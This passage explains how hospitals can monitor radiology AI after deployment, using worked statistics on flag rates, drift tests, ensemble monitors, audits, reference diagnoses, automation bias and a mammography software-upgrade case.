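A larger sample narrows the limits, but too slowly. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fall, the hospital would need about 205,000 X-rays. At 50,000 a year, that would take about four years. With confirmed diagnoses, it would need only 33 patients with cancer. Even after 205,000 X-rays, the hospital couldn't be sure that sensitivity had fallen, because a rise in specificity from 90% to 90.2% would also lower the flag rate to 10.6%.

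A fall in sensitivity is easier to detect from the flag rate where the disease is common and false alarms are rare. In Emory's first evaluation of its head CT software, 6.5% of scans showed bleeding according to their reports, and specificity was 97.4%. A 20-point fall in sensitivity would lower the flag rate from 7.7% to 6.4%. Detecting this would take about 3,400 scans, which Emory performs in less than a month. But the flag rate would fall just as far if the share of patients with bleeding dropped from 6.5% to 4.9%, so someone would still have to find out which had happened.

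### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Kore and colleagues used the arrival of COVID-19 to test such methods. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and an AI that looks for 14 findings. In March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, suddenly became frequent, and fewer patients came in with other diseases.

Kore and colleagues tracked the AI's performance through the first wave, judging it against diagnoses that software had extracted from the radiologists' reports. They used the AUROC, averaged over all the findings. The AUROC is the probability that the AI gives a higher score to a random patient with a finding than to a random patient without it.

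The other was a test for drift that needed no diagnoses. It reduced each image to 512 numbers, combined these with the AI's 14 outputs, and compared 500 recent images with 500 earlier ones. It then shuffled the images between the two groups many times to calculate how often chance would produce as large a difference. A probability below 5% counted as drift.

The AUROC barely changed, but the drift test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that measured performance is a poor guide to whether the patients have changed.

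The AI may have remained just as good at detecting its 14 findings, so the drift test did not necessarily catch a failure that the AUROC missed. But COVID-19 was not one of the 14, so the AUROC could not measure how well the AI handled patients with the new disease. A hospital would want to know that its X-rays had changed, if only to check whether the AUROC still covered what mattered.

Smaller changes were much harder to detect. In a second set of experiments, Kore and colleagues replaced part of a random sample with images from one group of patients, such as men. With 500 images, the test never came close to detecting the change, even when the added men made up half the sample. With 4,000 images, it detected the change once the added men made up 40%, which would bring the share of men to 70% if half the original patients were men. Even a busy department needs about a month to collect 4,000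 images.

The test's sensitivity also depended on the type of patient added. It detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% addition of patients over 65. This may be partly because young adults were only 6% of the original patients, so adding 5% nearly doubled their share. Kore and colleagues found that this explanation did not hold for inpatients and outpatients, and they leave the question open. They warn that a drift test may protect some groups of patients better than others.

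They also suggest using drift detection to keep sampled audits representative. Suppose an AI is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women. If 90% of the patients are men, the overall error rate is 9.2%. If the mix reverses, the rate rises to 18.8%, but an audit that still samples 90 men and 10 women will still show about 9%. A drift alarm would alert the auditors that the sample needs to change.

### Changes that do no harm

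Many changes in the input have little effect on the AI's predictions. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes one such change at Clalit Health Services, which uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients are likely to need hospital care. In mid-2023 its monitoring system detected a shift in the results of a blood test for lactate dehydrogenase, caused by a new testing kit introduced that March. The model gave this test little weight, but according to the paper, such a shift could have affected the predictions if the test had been more important.

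Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built an experiment around this problem. They used two public AI models for chest X-rays, each of which converts an image into 1,024 numbers, its *internal representation*. The last layer of the model then calculates the outputs z from the representation h:

z = Wh + b

W and b are fixed. If a change δ in the representation h satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, and the outputs stay the same. The models have so few outputs that changes along 1,013 of the representation's 1,024 independent directions don't affect them.

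Badea and colleagues made six changes of this harmless kind. A monitor that compared representations raised an alarm all six times, and one that compared outputs never did. They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%.

Badea and colleagues measured harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for disease, 0 for none). The average shift in the AI's output probabilities predicted the rise in this score with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average rise. The representation monitor was more sensitive, but it predicted the rise no better than the guess. However, a measure based on the representation best predicted the loss in the AI's ability to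 rank sick patients above healthy ones.

The changes were artificial, and neither model reached the minimum accuracy the team had set in advance. The team therefore repeated the experiment with two more accurate models of different designs, and the representation monitor again raised an alarm at every harmless change. It also missed all six deliberate shifts in the outputs, while the output monitor detected the four largest. A hospital that has the resources should monitor both representations and outputs.

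An alarm narrows the search to one scanner or one group of patients, but the hospital still has to find out whether patients are at risk. If the alarm concerns a new scanner, an expert could review 80 of its studies for technical defects, which would quickly reveal a badly cropped image or misplaced mark. The hospital still needs patients with confirmed diagnoses to determine whether the AI has begun to miss more cancers.

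### Asking five other models

Input and flag-rate monitoring apply mainly to groups of studies. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues at Stanford University developed the *Ensemble Monitoring Model* to estimate whether the AI is right about an individual patient. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), they tested it on nearly 3,000 studies with a commercial AI that looks for bleeding on head CTs.

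The team trained five models of different designs to do the same task as the commercial AI. When a scan arrives, all five analyse it at the same time as the commercial AI. The share that agree with the AI determines whether the radiologist sees a green, yellow or red signal. Red means that the radiologist should take a closer look. The method does not require access to the inner workings of the commercial product, which vendors rarely provide. It also works while the radiologist is still reading the scan.

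The monitoring model was most useful when the AI reported bleeding. Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that it improved the accuracy of these results by up to 38.57%. False alarms (red signals on correct results) stayed below 1% whether 5%, 15% or 30% of patients had a bleed. Where bleeds are rare, many of the AI's positive results are wrong, so warnings about the wrong ones can prevent a lot of unnecessary concern.

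When the AI reported no bleeding, a warning's benefit depended on prevalence. At 5% prevalence, 98% of these results were already correct, and at 15%, 93% were. Both figures imply about 85% at 30% prevalence. Suppose a warning catches half of the wrong results but also appears on 5% of the correct ones. For every 1,000 negative results, the radiologist would find 75 missed bleeds and get about 43 false alarms at 30% prevalence, compared with 10 missed bleeds and 49 false alarms at 5%. Fang and colleagues likewise found that false alarms often outweighed the benefit at low prevalence.

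Agreement is also less reassuring if all the models make the same mistakes. When the monitoring model was wrong, the scan typically showed an extremely subtle bleed or something that closely resembled one. Radiologists also find these scans difficult, so the method is weakest on some of the cases where a second opinion would be most welcome.

The method still needs some reference diagnoses, because its five models learn from labelled scans. It achieved nearly its best results with a quarter of the training data, or 4,592 patients, and 918 patients were enough at 5% prevalence. A hospital would need a new labelled set for each disease. Performance also differed by sex, age and race, perhaps because some groups were too rare in the training data. All these results come from the method's developers and measure how well it identifies the AI's errors, not whether radiologists who see the signals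 make fewer mistakes.

### Monitoring as a hypothesis test

Many hospitals monitor AI with a dashboard, a page of charts that somebody looks at from time to time. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that this is too informal. Two people may disagree about whether a dip in a chart matters, and neither can say how often such a dip occurs by chance. Dolin and colleagues want each check to be a statistical test with known error rates.

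They propose two kinds of test. The first asks whether the data have changed:

H₀: p₀ = p₁, against H₁: p₀ ≠ p₁

Here p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of the patients' data before and after deployment. The second asks whether performance has fallen by more than the hospital can tolerate:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ and M₁ are the values of a performance measure, such as sensitivity, and τ is the largest acceptable decline. In both tests, the hospital assumes H₀ is true until the evidence against it is strong enough. It chooses in advance what rates of false alarms and missed real changes it will accept. These rates correspond to the supplier's risk and consumer's risk in sampled inspection, so Dolin and colleagues are asking for the same discipline in continuous monitoring.

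To choose τ, the hospital must decide what would count as harm. Suppose it will tolerate a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% but wants to detect a fall to 70%. With the customary limits of 5% and 10% on the two risks, it needs about 70 patients with confirmed cancer, compared with 33 without the tolerance. A dashboard would show the same falling line in both cases, but not whether the hospital had enough patients to draw a conclusion.

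Formal tests also make the number of false alarms predictable. Suppose a hospital has 17 algorithms and tests ten settings on each every week, for a total of 8,840 tests a year. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, staff will investigate about 440 changes that never happened. With control limits of three standard deviations, the number falls to about 24. Dolin and colleagues point to newer procedures that limit the share of alarms that are false by adjusting the thresholds as tests accumulate.

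A third test uses whether each prediction was correct to look for errors that have become concentrated in one group of patients. If an AI gets worse for women and better for men, its average performance may not change even though a larger share of its errors now affects women.

The proposal's first test is weak because it has no tolerance for small differences. Patients vary from month to month, so with enough images the test will almost always find a significant difference. It also assumes that the studies within each period are independent, but the same patient may have several scans in a week. The second test avoids flagging trivial changes but requires confirmed diagnoses, and Dolin and colleagues list the shortage of these as an unsolved problem. One response is to monitor continuously for data shifts and obtain diagnoses only after an alarm, mainly for the cases about which the AI is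 least certain.

A plan to audit only after a monitoring alarm can fail when a new guideline changes the correct answer but not the images. Neither input nor output monitoring will detect that change, so the hospital also needs some audits on a fixed schedule.

Dolin and colleagues compare their proposal with three alternatives. An AI that keeps learning from new cases could adapt to drift, but it would need a steady supply of diagnoses and would leave the hospital without a fixed version to audit. *Bayesian change-point detection* continuously updates the probability that a change has occurred, but it depends on prior assumptions that hospitals rarely have good evidence for. *Conformal prediction* gives a range of possible answers that widens when the AI is uncertain. Dolin and colleagues say its alarms tend to come only after performance has fallen and do not show which patients are affected.

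### Seventeen algorithms at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic's radiology team has published one of the few accounts of routine monitoring. Its 17 algorithms together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team began monitoring in earnest in spring 2024, with daily automatic alerts for crashes and memory problems, weekly charts of use and scan settings, and a full annual review of each algorithm.

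Simple counts were the most informative. In addition to the nerve-fibre algorithm that stopped receiving images, Cook and colleagues found a prostate algorithm whose weekly runs had dropped to zero after a change in the hospital's computer systems. When they learned that another model was already available for the task, they retired theirs. A third chart showed a sudden peak in the number of times radiologists had accepted or rejected body-composition measurements. A new user who wanted the results of a kidney-stone algorithm had been responding to these measurements by mistake, which could have put unwanted information into patients' records. The team improved its training materials in response.

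Weekly counts work less well for rarely used software. The usual control limits are the average plus or minus three times the square root of the average. The nerve-fibre algorithm averages 29 runs a week, which gives a lower limit of about 13, so a week with no runs is clearly abnormal. Three of the 17 algorithms average four runs a week or fewer. Their lower limit is below zero, so a week with no runs doesn't cross it, and an algorithm that averages four runs will have such a week about once a year by chance.

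The crashes on images from the new CT scanners were harder to explain because specialists reported them one at a time and each case seemed different. The team found the cause only after comparing a year of successful and failed runs. The algorithm failed on images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, which the new scanners often produced. Some of these images ran for more than an hour before failing, longer than a specialist would have needed to do the work by hand. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm and began developing a new model that could handle them.

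Before 2024, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing. Cook and colleagues say that they now find such problems themselves, but they give no before-and-after figures. They do not report finding a decline in diagnostic accuracy. Most of their algorithms outline organs or process images, so their experience is limited evidence of whether the same methods would reveal missed disease. For three of the algorithms, they have something close to a reference standard, because specialists correct the AI's outlines by hand and the team saves the corrected versions. In the annual reviews, the team measures how much the AI's outlines overlap with the corrected ones and checks whether the overlap varies with the scan settings.

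## Which diagnosis the AI should be judged against

The AI can be judged against specialists' corrected outlines (like those the Mayo Clinic saves), an expert's verdict in a sampled inspection, or a radiologist's report in a full comparison. Each is useful only if the specialist was right. The Royal College of Radiologists would ideally judge the AI against pathology or the patient's final outcome, but accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. The choice of reference can change the conclusion about the same software.

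In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same decisions against two sets of reference diagnoses. They had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis on 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with a deliberately imperfect AI. Against the labels in a public image collection, the AI's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing the labels or the AI's results, and found 23 of the 50 too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that chance could explain.

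Shared errors may have inflated the first result. The AI had learned from labels in the same collection, so if mild disease often went unlabeled, the AI would miss it too, and a student who followed the AI would get credit for a wrong answer. But the panel may have been no more accurate than the labels. Its members agreed poorly on which knees were diseased (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement), and Baltay and colleagues describe their standard as a competing reference, not a proven improvement.

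### Moscow's clinical score

In Moscow, an expert radiologist gave the mammography service Celsus two marks for each sampled study, one for where it had placed its marks on the image and one for its interpretation. According to the scoring table that Vasilev and colleagues published, each mark is 1 if the expert agrees with the AI, 0.5 if the AI found only some of the abnormalities, 0.25 for a false positive and 0 for a false negative. The score for the month is

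clinical score = (L + I) / 2 × 100%

where L is the average mark for location and I is the average for interpretation. The text of the paper contradicts the table by giving a false positive 0 instead of 0.25.

Services that make very different errors can have the same average score. Suppose the expert gives each study the same mark for location and interpretation. A service with 63 correct results, 36 false positives and 1 missed disease in 100 studies then scores 72, the same as one with 67 correct results, 20 false positives and 13 missed diseases. A hospital would much rather have the first service, so it should report the number of each type of error alongside the score.

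Celsus's score rose from 63.4 to 72.0 during 2022. If those figures are for single months, the rise is weak evidence of improvement, because a score based on 80 studies would typically vary by four or five points by chance. The programme also used one reviewer at a time and replaced that reviewer in month 15, so the two figures come from different reviewers.

Vasilev and colleagues attribute the fall in the score in months 15 and 16 to the new reviewer, but the developer also installed a new version of the AI in month 15. On the fixed set of 100 calibration cases, the new version had higher sensitivity than the previous one (92% instead of 84%) but lower specificity (78% instead of 86%). Most women in the monthly samples had normal or benign results, so a fall in specificity of that size would lower the score by about five points, and the better sensitivity would raise it by only about one.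 However, the difference in specificity amounts to only four extra false alarms among the calibration set's 50 healthy women. The new reviewer, the new software or both could have caused the dip.

The programme could have tested whether the new software or the new reviewer caused the drop in scores by having both reviewers score the old and new versions on the same studies. If both reviewers gave the new version lower scores, the software would be the likely cause. If the new reviewer scored both versions lower than the previous reviewer did, the likely cause would be the change of reviewer.

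### When experts disagree

Routine second readings show how often one radiologist misses what another sees. At a Stockholm hospital, a specialist re-reads every emergency head CT within a few days of the first report, which a trainee usually writes. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed bleeding on 176 of 3,902 scans. The first reader missed 24 of the bleeds and the second missed 8. An audit that used the first reader's report as its reference would therefore have counted some of the AI's correct flags as false alarms.

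Using two reviewers reduces such errors, but by less than if they erred independently, because the same cancers tend to be hard for everyone. If each reviewer missed 12% of cancers independently, both would miss only 1.4%. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists read mammograms after a first reader, which was either a colleague or an AI. The second readers missed about 12% of cancers overall but 32 of the 52 that the first reader had missed. They could see the first reader's marks, so the absence of a mark may also have influenced them.

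Each reviewer should therefore work without seeing the other's verdict or the AI's output. Reviewers who follow the same AI can agree on its mistakes, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accurate diagnoses. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, the agreement score between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they had the AI's help. When most of the radiologists contradicted the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 cases.

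A reviewer who judges the AI's marks has to see them eventually, so the reviewer should first record a diagnosis from the original images, and only then open the AI's output and score it. If two reviewers disagree, a third can decide, or the two can discuss the case. But Baltay and colleagues found that X-rays with identical initial ratings could receive different final grades after discussion.

Leaving out the disputed cases makes the reference look more reliable than it is. In the knee study, the panel's agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.52 after Baltay and colleagues excluded the 23 doubtful X-rays. Moscow's calibration set for mammography also contains only studies on which two experts agreed. An AI may do well on such a set and still do poorly on the ambiguous images that radiologists see every day. A hospital should keep the disputed cases and report three sets of results, with those cases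 counted as diseased, counted as healthy, and excluded.

Repeated cases can reveal a change in the reviewers. A hospital could save 20 old studies with the AI's original output and mix them into the sample every few months. The images and output would be the same each time, so a consistent fall in the scores for these studies would suggest that reviewers had become stricter. To detect a change in the software, the hospital would run the current version on a fixed set of images with settled diagnoses. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends testing the software regularly on images representative of each hospital's own patients.

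### Reports written with the AI's help

Clinical reports also contain mistakes, but experts can review the cases where the AI and the report disagree and correct the mistakes that count against the AI. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists reading in the usual way found 105 of 115 cancers, and only the AI found the other 10.

A more serious problem arises when the radiologist sees the AI's result before writing the report, because the report then partly reflects that result. How far this distorts an audit depends on how often radiologists follow the AI when it is wrong.

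Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had 10 experienced readers from the NHS breast screening programme interpret 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. The reference diagnosis came from pathology or three years of follow-up, so it did not depend on the readers' opinions. On the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at fewer points per second on these images when using the AI.

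The AI's false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The readers had little experience working with AI, and misses were far more common in the test than in ordinary screening, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a hospital.

Less experienced readers are more vulnerable to an AI's false alarms. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, showed nine radiologists scans on which an AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Trainees rated those spots as certainly normal 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with it. The most experienced radiologists did so 63% of the time in both conditions.

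Other experiments suggest that neither experience nor an explanation reliably protects clinicians from an AI's errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly, but only 45.5% when a supposed AI gave them a wrong suggestion. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a trial in which a biased AI reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which part of the image the AI had relied on did not significantly help.

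Hiding some of the AI's results only partly solves the problem. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians' accuracy on cases the AI got wrong was 63% without the AI and 53% with it. Hiding selected results brought accuracy back to 62%, but led clinicians to miss more disease.

Some evidence points the other way. Sossavi and colleagues found that readers had about twice the odds of reaching a correct final decision when a wrong first opinion came from an AI rather than a colleague. Most of this advantage came from readers dismissing the AI's false alarms, however, so it is weak evidence that they would find cancers the AI missed. The Moscow head CT study is stronger counter-evidence, because radiologists who could see the AI's results still reported all 45 bleeds in the sample that the AI had missed.

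Radiologists say they rarely defer to AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. But a radiologist who looks at the AI's result first may never form a separate impression. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane argues that people cannot feel this bias toward the AI's result in themselves. A hospital should therefore measure the bias rather than ask staff whether they have it.

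### How reliance flatters the AI

Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the AI finds 80 of them. The radiologists report all 80, and also find some of the 20 that the AI missed. The hospital then uses their reports to calculate the AI's sensitivity:

| | Radiologists work independently | Radiologists rely on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the AI | 80 | 80 |
| Found only by radiologists | 12 | 2 |
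| Missed by both | 8 | 18 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80 / 92 = 87% | 80 / 82 = 98% |

The AI is the same in both columns, and its true sensitivity is 80%. Its apparent sensitivity is higher in the second column because the radiologists miss the disease in 10 more patients, and the calculation leaves those patients out. The number of disagreements over missed disease also falls from 12 to 2, which looks like an improvement.

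In general, if radiologists confirm everything the AI finds,

apparent sensitivity = Se / [Se + (1 − Se) × r]

where Se is the AI's true sensitivity and r is the share of its misses that radiologists catch. If r fell from 71% to 39%, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, an AI with a true sensitivity of 80% would appear to improve from 85% to 91%.

Growing reliance could even hide a decline in the AI's sensitivity. If its true sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% while r fell from 60% to 10%, its apparent sensitivity would rise from 87% to 96%. Comparisons made in shadow mode avoid this problem, but they end when the AI goes live, which is when reliance can begin.

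Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and to note every disagreement. If the reporting software saved that first reading, the hospital could compare the AI's result with an opinion the AI had not influenced, and count how often radiologists changed a correct reading to match a wrong AI result. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose tracking agreement with wrong AI advice as a routine safety measure.

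An extra step on every study would take time, and one radiologist interviewed by Chow and colleagues objected that clicking a button each time defeats the purpose of AI. Voluntary feedback is no substitute for that step. Radiologists agreed with Celsus in 79.2% of their responses, but they responded for only about 1.4% of the mammograms it processed. Another interviewed radiologist warned that users tend to click when they see an error and ignore normal results. It would be better to hide the AI's result on a small random share of studies until the radiologist has recorded a reading.

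### What agreement hides

Sending an expert only the cases where the AI and the radiologist disagree saves a great deal of work, but it assumes that both are right whenever they agree. If both miss a tumour, the expert never sees the study and cannot correct the mistake.

Järlevi and colleagues relied on this assumption in Stockholm. They compared three commercial AIs with the two routine readings, and reviewed the 385 scans that were positive or inconclusive on at least one of the five. They accepted the other 3,517 as negative without further review. The best AI found 159 of the 176 confirmed bleeds, a sensitivity of 90.3%.

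Järlevi and colleagues acknowledge that all five may have missed subtle bleeds, which they say could slightly inflate specificity and the negative predictive value. Missed bleeds would affect sensitivity much more. If 1% of the 3,517 scans contained a bleed, the AI would have missed 35 more bleeds and its sensitivity would be 75%, while its specificity would stay at about 99%.

The real effect was probably much smaller. In Moscow, experts found no bleeding on 2,011 head CTs that the AI and the radiologist had both called negative, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit for the rate of shared misses at about 0.15%. At that rate, the Stockholm scans would include about five shared misses and the best AI's sensitivity would be 88%. Shared misses may be more common in cancer screening, where early tumours can be very faint.

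A hospital can estimate their number by having an expert re-read a random sample of the agreed negatives:

estimated shared misses = N × k / m

N is the number of agreed negatives, m is the number re-read, and k is the number of misses found among those re-read. Suppose the 100 diseased patients in the first column of the table were among 10,000 studies, and the AI and the radiologists agreed that 9,000 studies were negative. Reviewing only the disagreements would put the AI's sensitivity at 80 / (80 + 12), or 87%. If the expert also re-read 1,000 agreed negatives and found one miss, the estimate would be nine misses among all 9,000. The estimated sensitivity would then be 80 / (80 + 12 + 9), or 79%, close to the true 80%.

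The estimate is unbiased but imprecise. One miss in 1,000 is compatible with anywhere from almost none to as many as 50 misses among the 9,000, so the true sensitivity could range from 56% to 87%. Combining several months of data would narrow the range. The hospital should publish this range, because a figure of 87% based only on disagreements does not show the uncertainty.

### Biopsies, follow-up and later cancers

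Pathology and the patient's later course are the strongest references because they add information that was not in the original image. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious mass is cancer, and a repeat head CT can show whether a faint white patch was blood. Neither is infallible, and the hospital has to set a time limit for follow-up. Sossavi and colleagues counted a woman as free of cancer after two normal years, while Taib and colleagues required three. A longer follow-up reveals more slow-growing tumours that the AI missed, but also includes some that did not exist at the time of the scan.

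In breast screening, the most informative cases are *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. These can include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Vasilev and colleagues did not record them, so their study cannot show how many cancers were missed in the nearly 600,000 mammograms that Celsus processed.

Some interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram even in hindsight, so not every one is the AI's mistake. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers*, one AI located a smaller share of these invisible cancers than of cancers that had left faint signs or that radiologists had overlooked. A hospital therefore needs experts to decide which cancers were visible. They should re-read the old images mixed with others, as in the Polish smear audit.

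Outcome data are also incomplete, because doctors rarely order a biopsy for someone whose scan looks normal. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Doctors give 500 of the flagged patients a definitive test and find 50 cancers. They also test 900 of the 9,000 unflagged patients and find 2. Among the tested patients, the AI found 50 of 52 cancers, or 96%. But doctors tested half of the flagged patients and only a tenth of the others, so the tested group contains too few of the AI's misses.

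To correct for this, the hospital applies the cancer rate among the tested patients in each group to the whole group:

corrected sensitivity = N₁v₁ / (N₁v₁ + N₀v₀)

N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, and v₁ and v₀ are the shares of tested patients in each group who had cancer. The calculation gives 1,000 × 10% = 100 cancers among the flagged patients and 9,000 × 2/900 = 20 among the unflagged patients. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 100 / 120, or 83%.

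This correction works only if the hospital has kept the AI's result for every patient, including those nobody tested, and has tested some patients in both the flagged and unflagged groups. The tested patients in each group must also resemble the untested ones. If, among unflagged patients, doctors mainly tested those who were coughing up blood, the tested patients would be more likely to have cancer than the rest, and the correction would make the AI look worse than it is. The hospital could fix this by calculating the rates separately for patients with and without that symptom. If doctors chose patients because of a suspicion they never recorded, no formula could remove the bias.

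Random selection would solve the problem in principle, but a hospital can't biopsy a random sample of apparently healthy people. It can instead link all its patients to a cancer registry and wait for the diagnoses. Once the hospital knows which of last year's patients had cancer, it can calculate the share of the AI's misses that the original reports caught. This share is r in the earlier formula, and the hospital can use it to correct the quicker sensitivity estimates based on more recent reports, provided radiologists' reliance on the AI has not changed since.

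## How quickly each approach notices a change

How soon a hospital notices a change in an AI's output depends on the kind of change and the method of checking. A software update can change the output overnight, but a cancer registry may take a year or more to show that the AI has been missing tumours.

### The mammography upgrade

The Royal College of Radiologists uses a breast-screening case to warn hospitals about updates. After a routine software upgrade to the X-ray system, an AI tripled its recall rate (the share of women it would call back for further tests) and flagged nearly half of all studies. In this account, the clinical team noticed the change, and a new threshold brought the rate back down.

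The underlying data, from 55,916 women screened in Grampian, north-east Scotland, between April 2016 and March 2019, show two separate problems. Researchers ran the AI on the mammograms afterwards, so it never influenced anyone's care. With the developer's standard threshold, it flagged 47.7% of the women. About four fifths of the mammograms predated the X-ray software upgrade, so the upgrade cannot explain most of that figure. A sudden jump became visible only after the developer chose a higher threshold for the Grampian service. The AI's monthly recall rate was then 8.3–13.2% on images from the old X-ray software and 23.8–38.6% on images from the new.

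The service had five X-ray machines of the same model. Four received the upgrade, on different dates, and the AI's recall rate jumped on each machine at a different time. The researchers traced the jumps to the upgrade using the image file headers, which record the machine's software version. The AI had not changed, and neither had the human readers' behaviour. The first reader's monthly recall rate was 3.8–6.9% before the upgrade and 2.5–7.9% after it.

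The developer finally set a separate threshold for each version of the X-ray software, which lowered the AI's overall recall rate to 13.0%. That was still more than twice the first reader's rate of 5.4% for the same women, although the College describes it as in line with clinical expectations. The AI also found fewer cancers with the new thresholds. On the mammograms that the developer had not used for calibration, it found 277 of 303 cancers, compared with 298 at the standard threshold.

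*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography AI at two London screening services without showing its results to staff. The researchers had set the thresholds using images roughly eight years old. When they checked after about two weeks, the recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3% for the AI, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. They had wanted a gap of no more than two percentage points, so they adjusted the thresholds. The gap fell to 2.0 points at one service but was still 5.3 points at the other.

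Newer equipment was probably part of the cause. In the team's earlier tests on stored mammograms, the AI recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer X-ray model and 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor.

### A change that shows on the first day

The flag rate is the quickest signal because it needs no human reading. In London, the AI's result was typically ready 18 minutes after the screening, while the first human reading took about two days.

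Suppose an AI normally flags 16% of mammograms and a hospital takes 200 a day. On a daily control chart, the upper limit, set three standard deviations above the normal rate, is about 24%. If the flag rate triples to 48%, the chart will show it on the first day.

A change takes longer to detect when fewer women are examined. Even the busier machines in Grampian examined only about 20 women a day. With a baseline of 11%, the daily limit for one machine would be 32%. If the underlying rate rose to 30%, the daily figure would cross that limit on only about two days in five. A weekly chart for the same machine would have a limit of about 20%, so it would almost certainly show the rise within the first week.

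Comparing the AI's results with the readers' decisions takes a couple of days longer but helps to explain the change. A higher flag rate could mean that more women have cancer. In Grampian the human readers recalled about as many women as before, which suggested that the AI or the images had caused the rise.

An inspection for technical defects might never reveal this change, however often the hospital repeated it, because an unnecessary mark inside the breast is not a technical defect. Moscow's inspectors also draw a fixed 60 flagged and 20 unflagged studies, so the flagged share of their sample would stay the same even if the AI flagged three times as many women.

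Asking the expert to judge the diagnoses as well would hardly help, because nearly all the women an AI flags in screening are healthy. At Grampian's cancer rates, if the AI flagged three times as many women, false alarms among the 60 flagged studies would rise only from about 57 to 59.

The flag rate is the slowest signal for missed cancers. In the earlier chest X-ray example, the fall in sensitivity would take about four years to show up in the flag rate. The clinical reports would include enough cancers to detect the fall in less than a month, provided that radiologists found those cancers without relying on the AI.

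### Where a periodic audit loses time

If a fault begins in the middle of a reporting period, an audit can't detect it until the period ends. Somebody then draws the sample, experts review it, the hospital reports the result and the supplier looks for a remedy. The College lets each hospital decide how often to audit and sets no deadlines for these steps.

Suppose that drawing the sample takes two working days, expert review five, reporting three and the supplier's correction ten. That adds four weeks to the wait for the period to end. If the hospital processes 1,000 studies a week and the fault spoils one result in ten, the average consequences are:

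| Audit cycle | Wait for the period to end | Total delay | Patients with a spoiled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.5 weeks | 4.5 weeks | 450 |
| Monthly | 2.2 weeks | 6.2 weeks | 620 |
| Half-yearly | 13 weeks | 17 weeks | 1,700 |

Auditing monthly instead of half-yearly saves nearly 11 weeks, but moving from monthly to weekly saves less than two more, because the four weeks of work after each period remain. On these assumptions, the hospital would save more than that second change does, 13 working days, by pausing the AI as soon as the experts recognised a serious fault instead of waiting for the report and the supplier's correction.

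Engineers can notice some faults without waiting for an audit. Moscow's automatic log of missing and incomplete mammography results covers every study. The testers total the defects monthly, but engineers could check the log every morning.

The table also assumes that the first audit after the fault detects it, and that the hospital holds audits at all. Ten of the 16 radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed were not yet monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage.

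### A fault late in the month

An audit that covers a whole month can easily pass a service that broke down near the end of it. Suppose 2% of studies have defects for the first 20 days and 12% for the last ten. The average for the month is

(20 × 2% + 10 × 12%) / 30 = 5.3%

If inspectors draw 80 studies at random and allow 2 defects, this month will pass about 19% of the time. Under Moscow's rule, which allows 8, it will pass 97% of the time. The fault continues through the following month, when 12% of all studies have defects. The stricter rule would almost certainly detect it by then, but under Moscow's rule the month would still have a 37% chance of passing.

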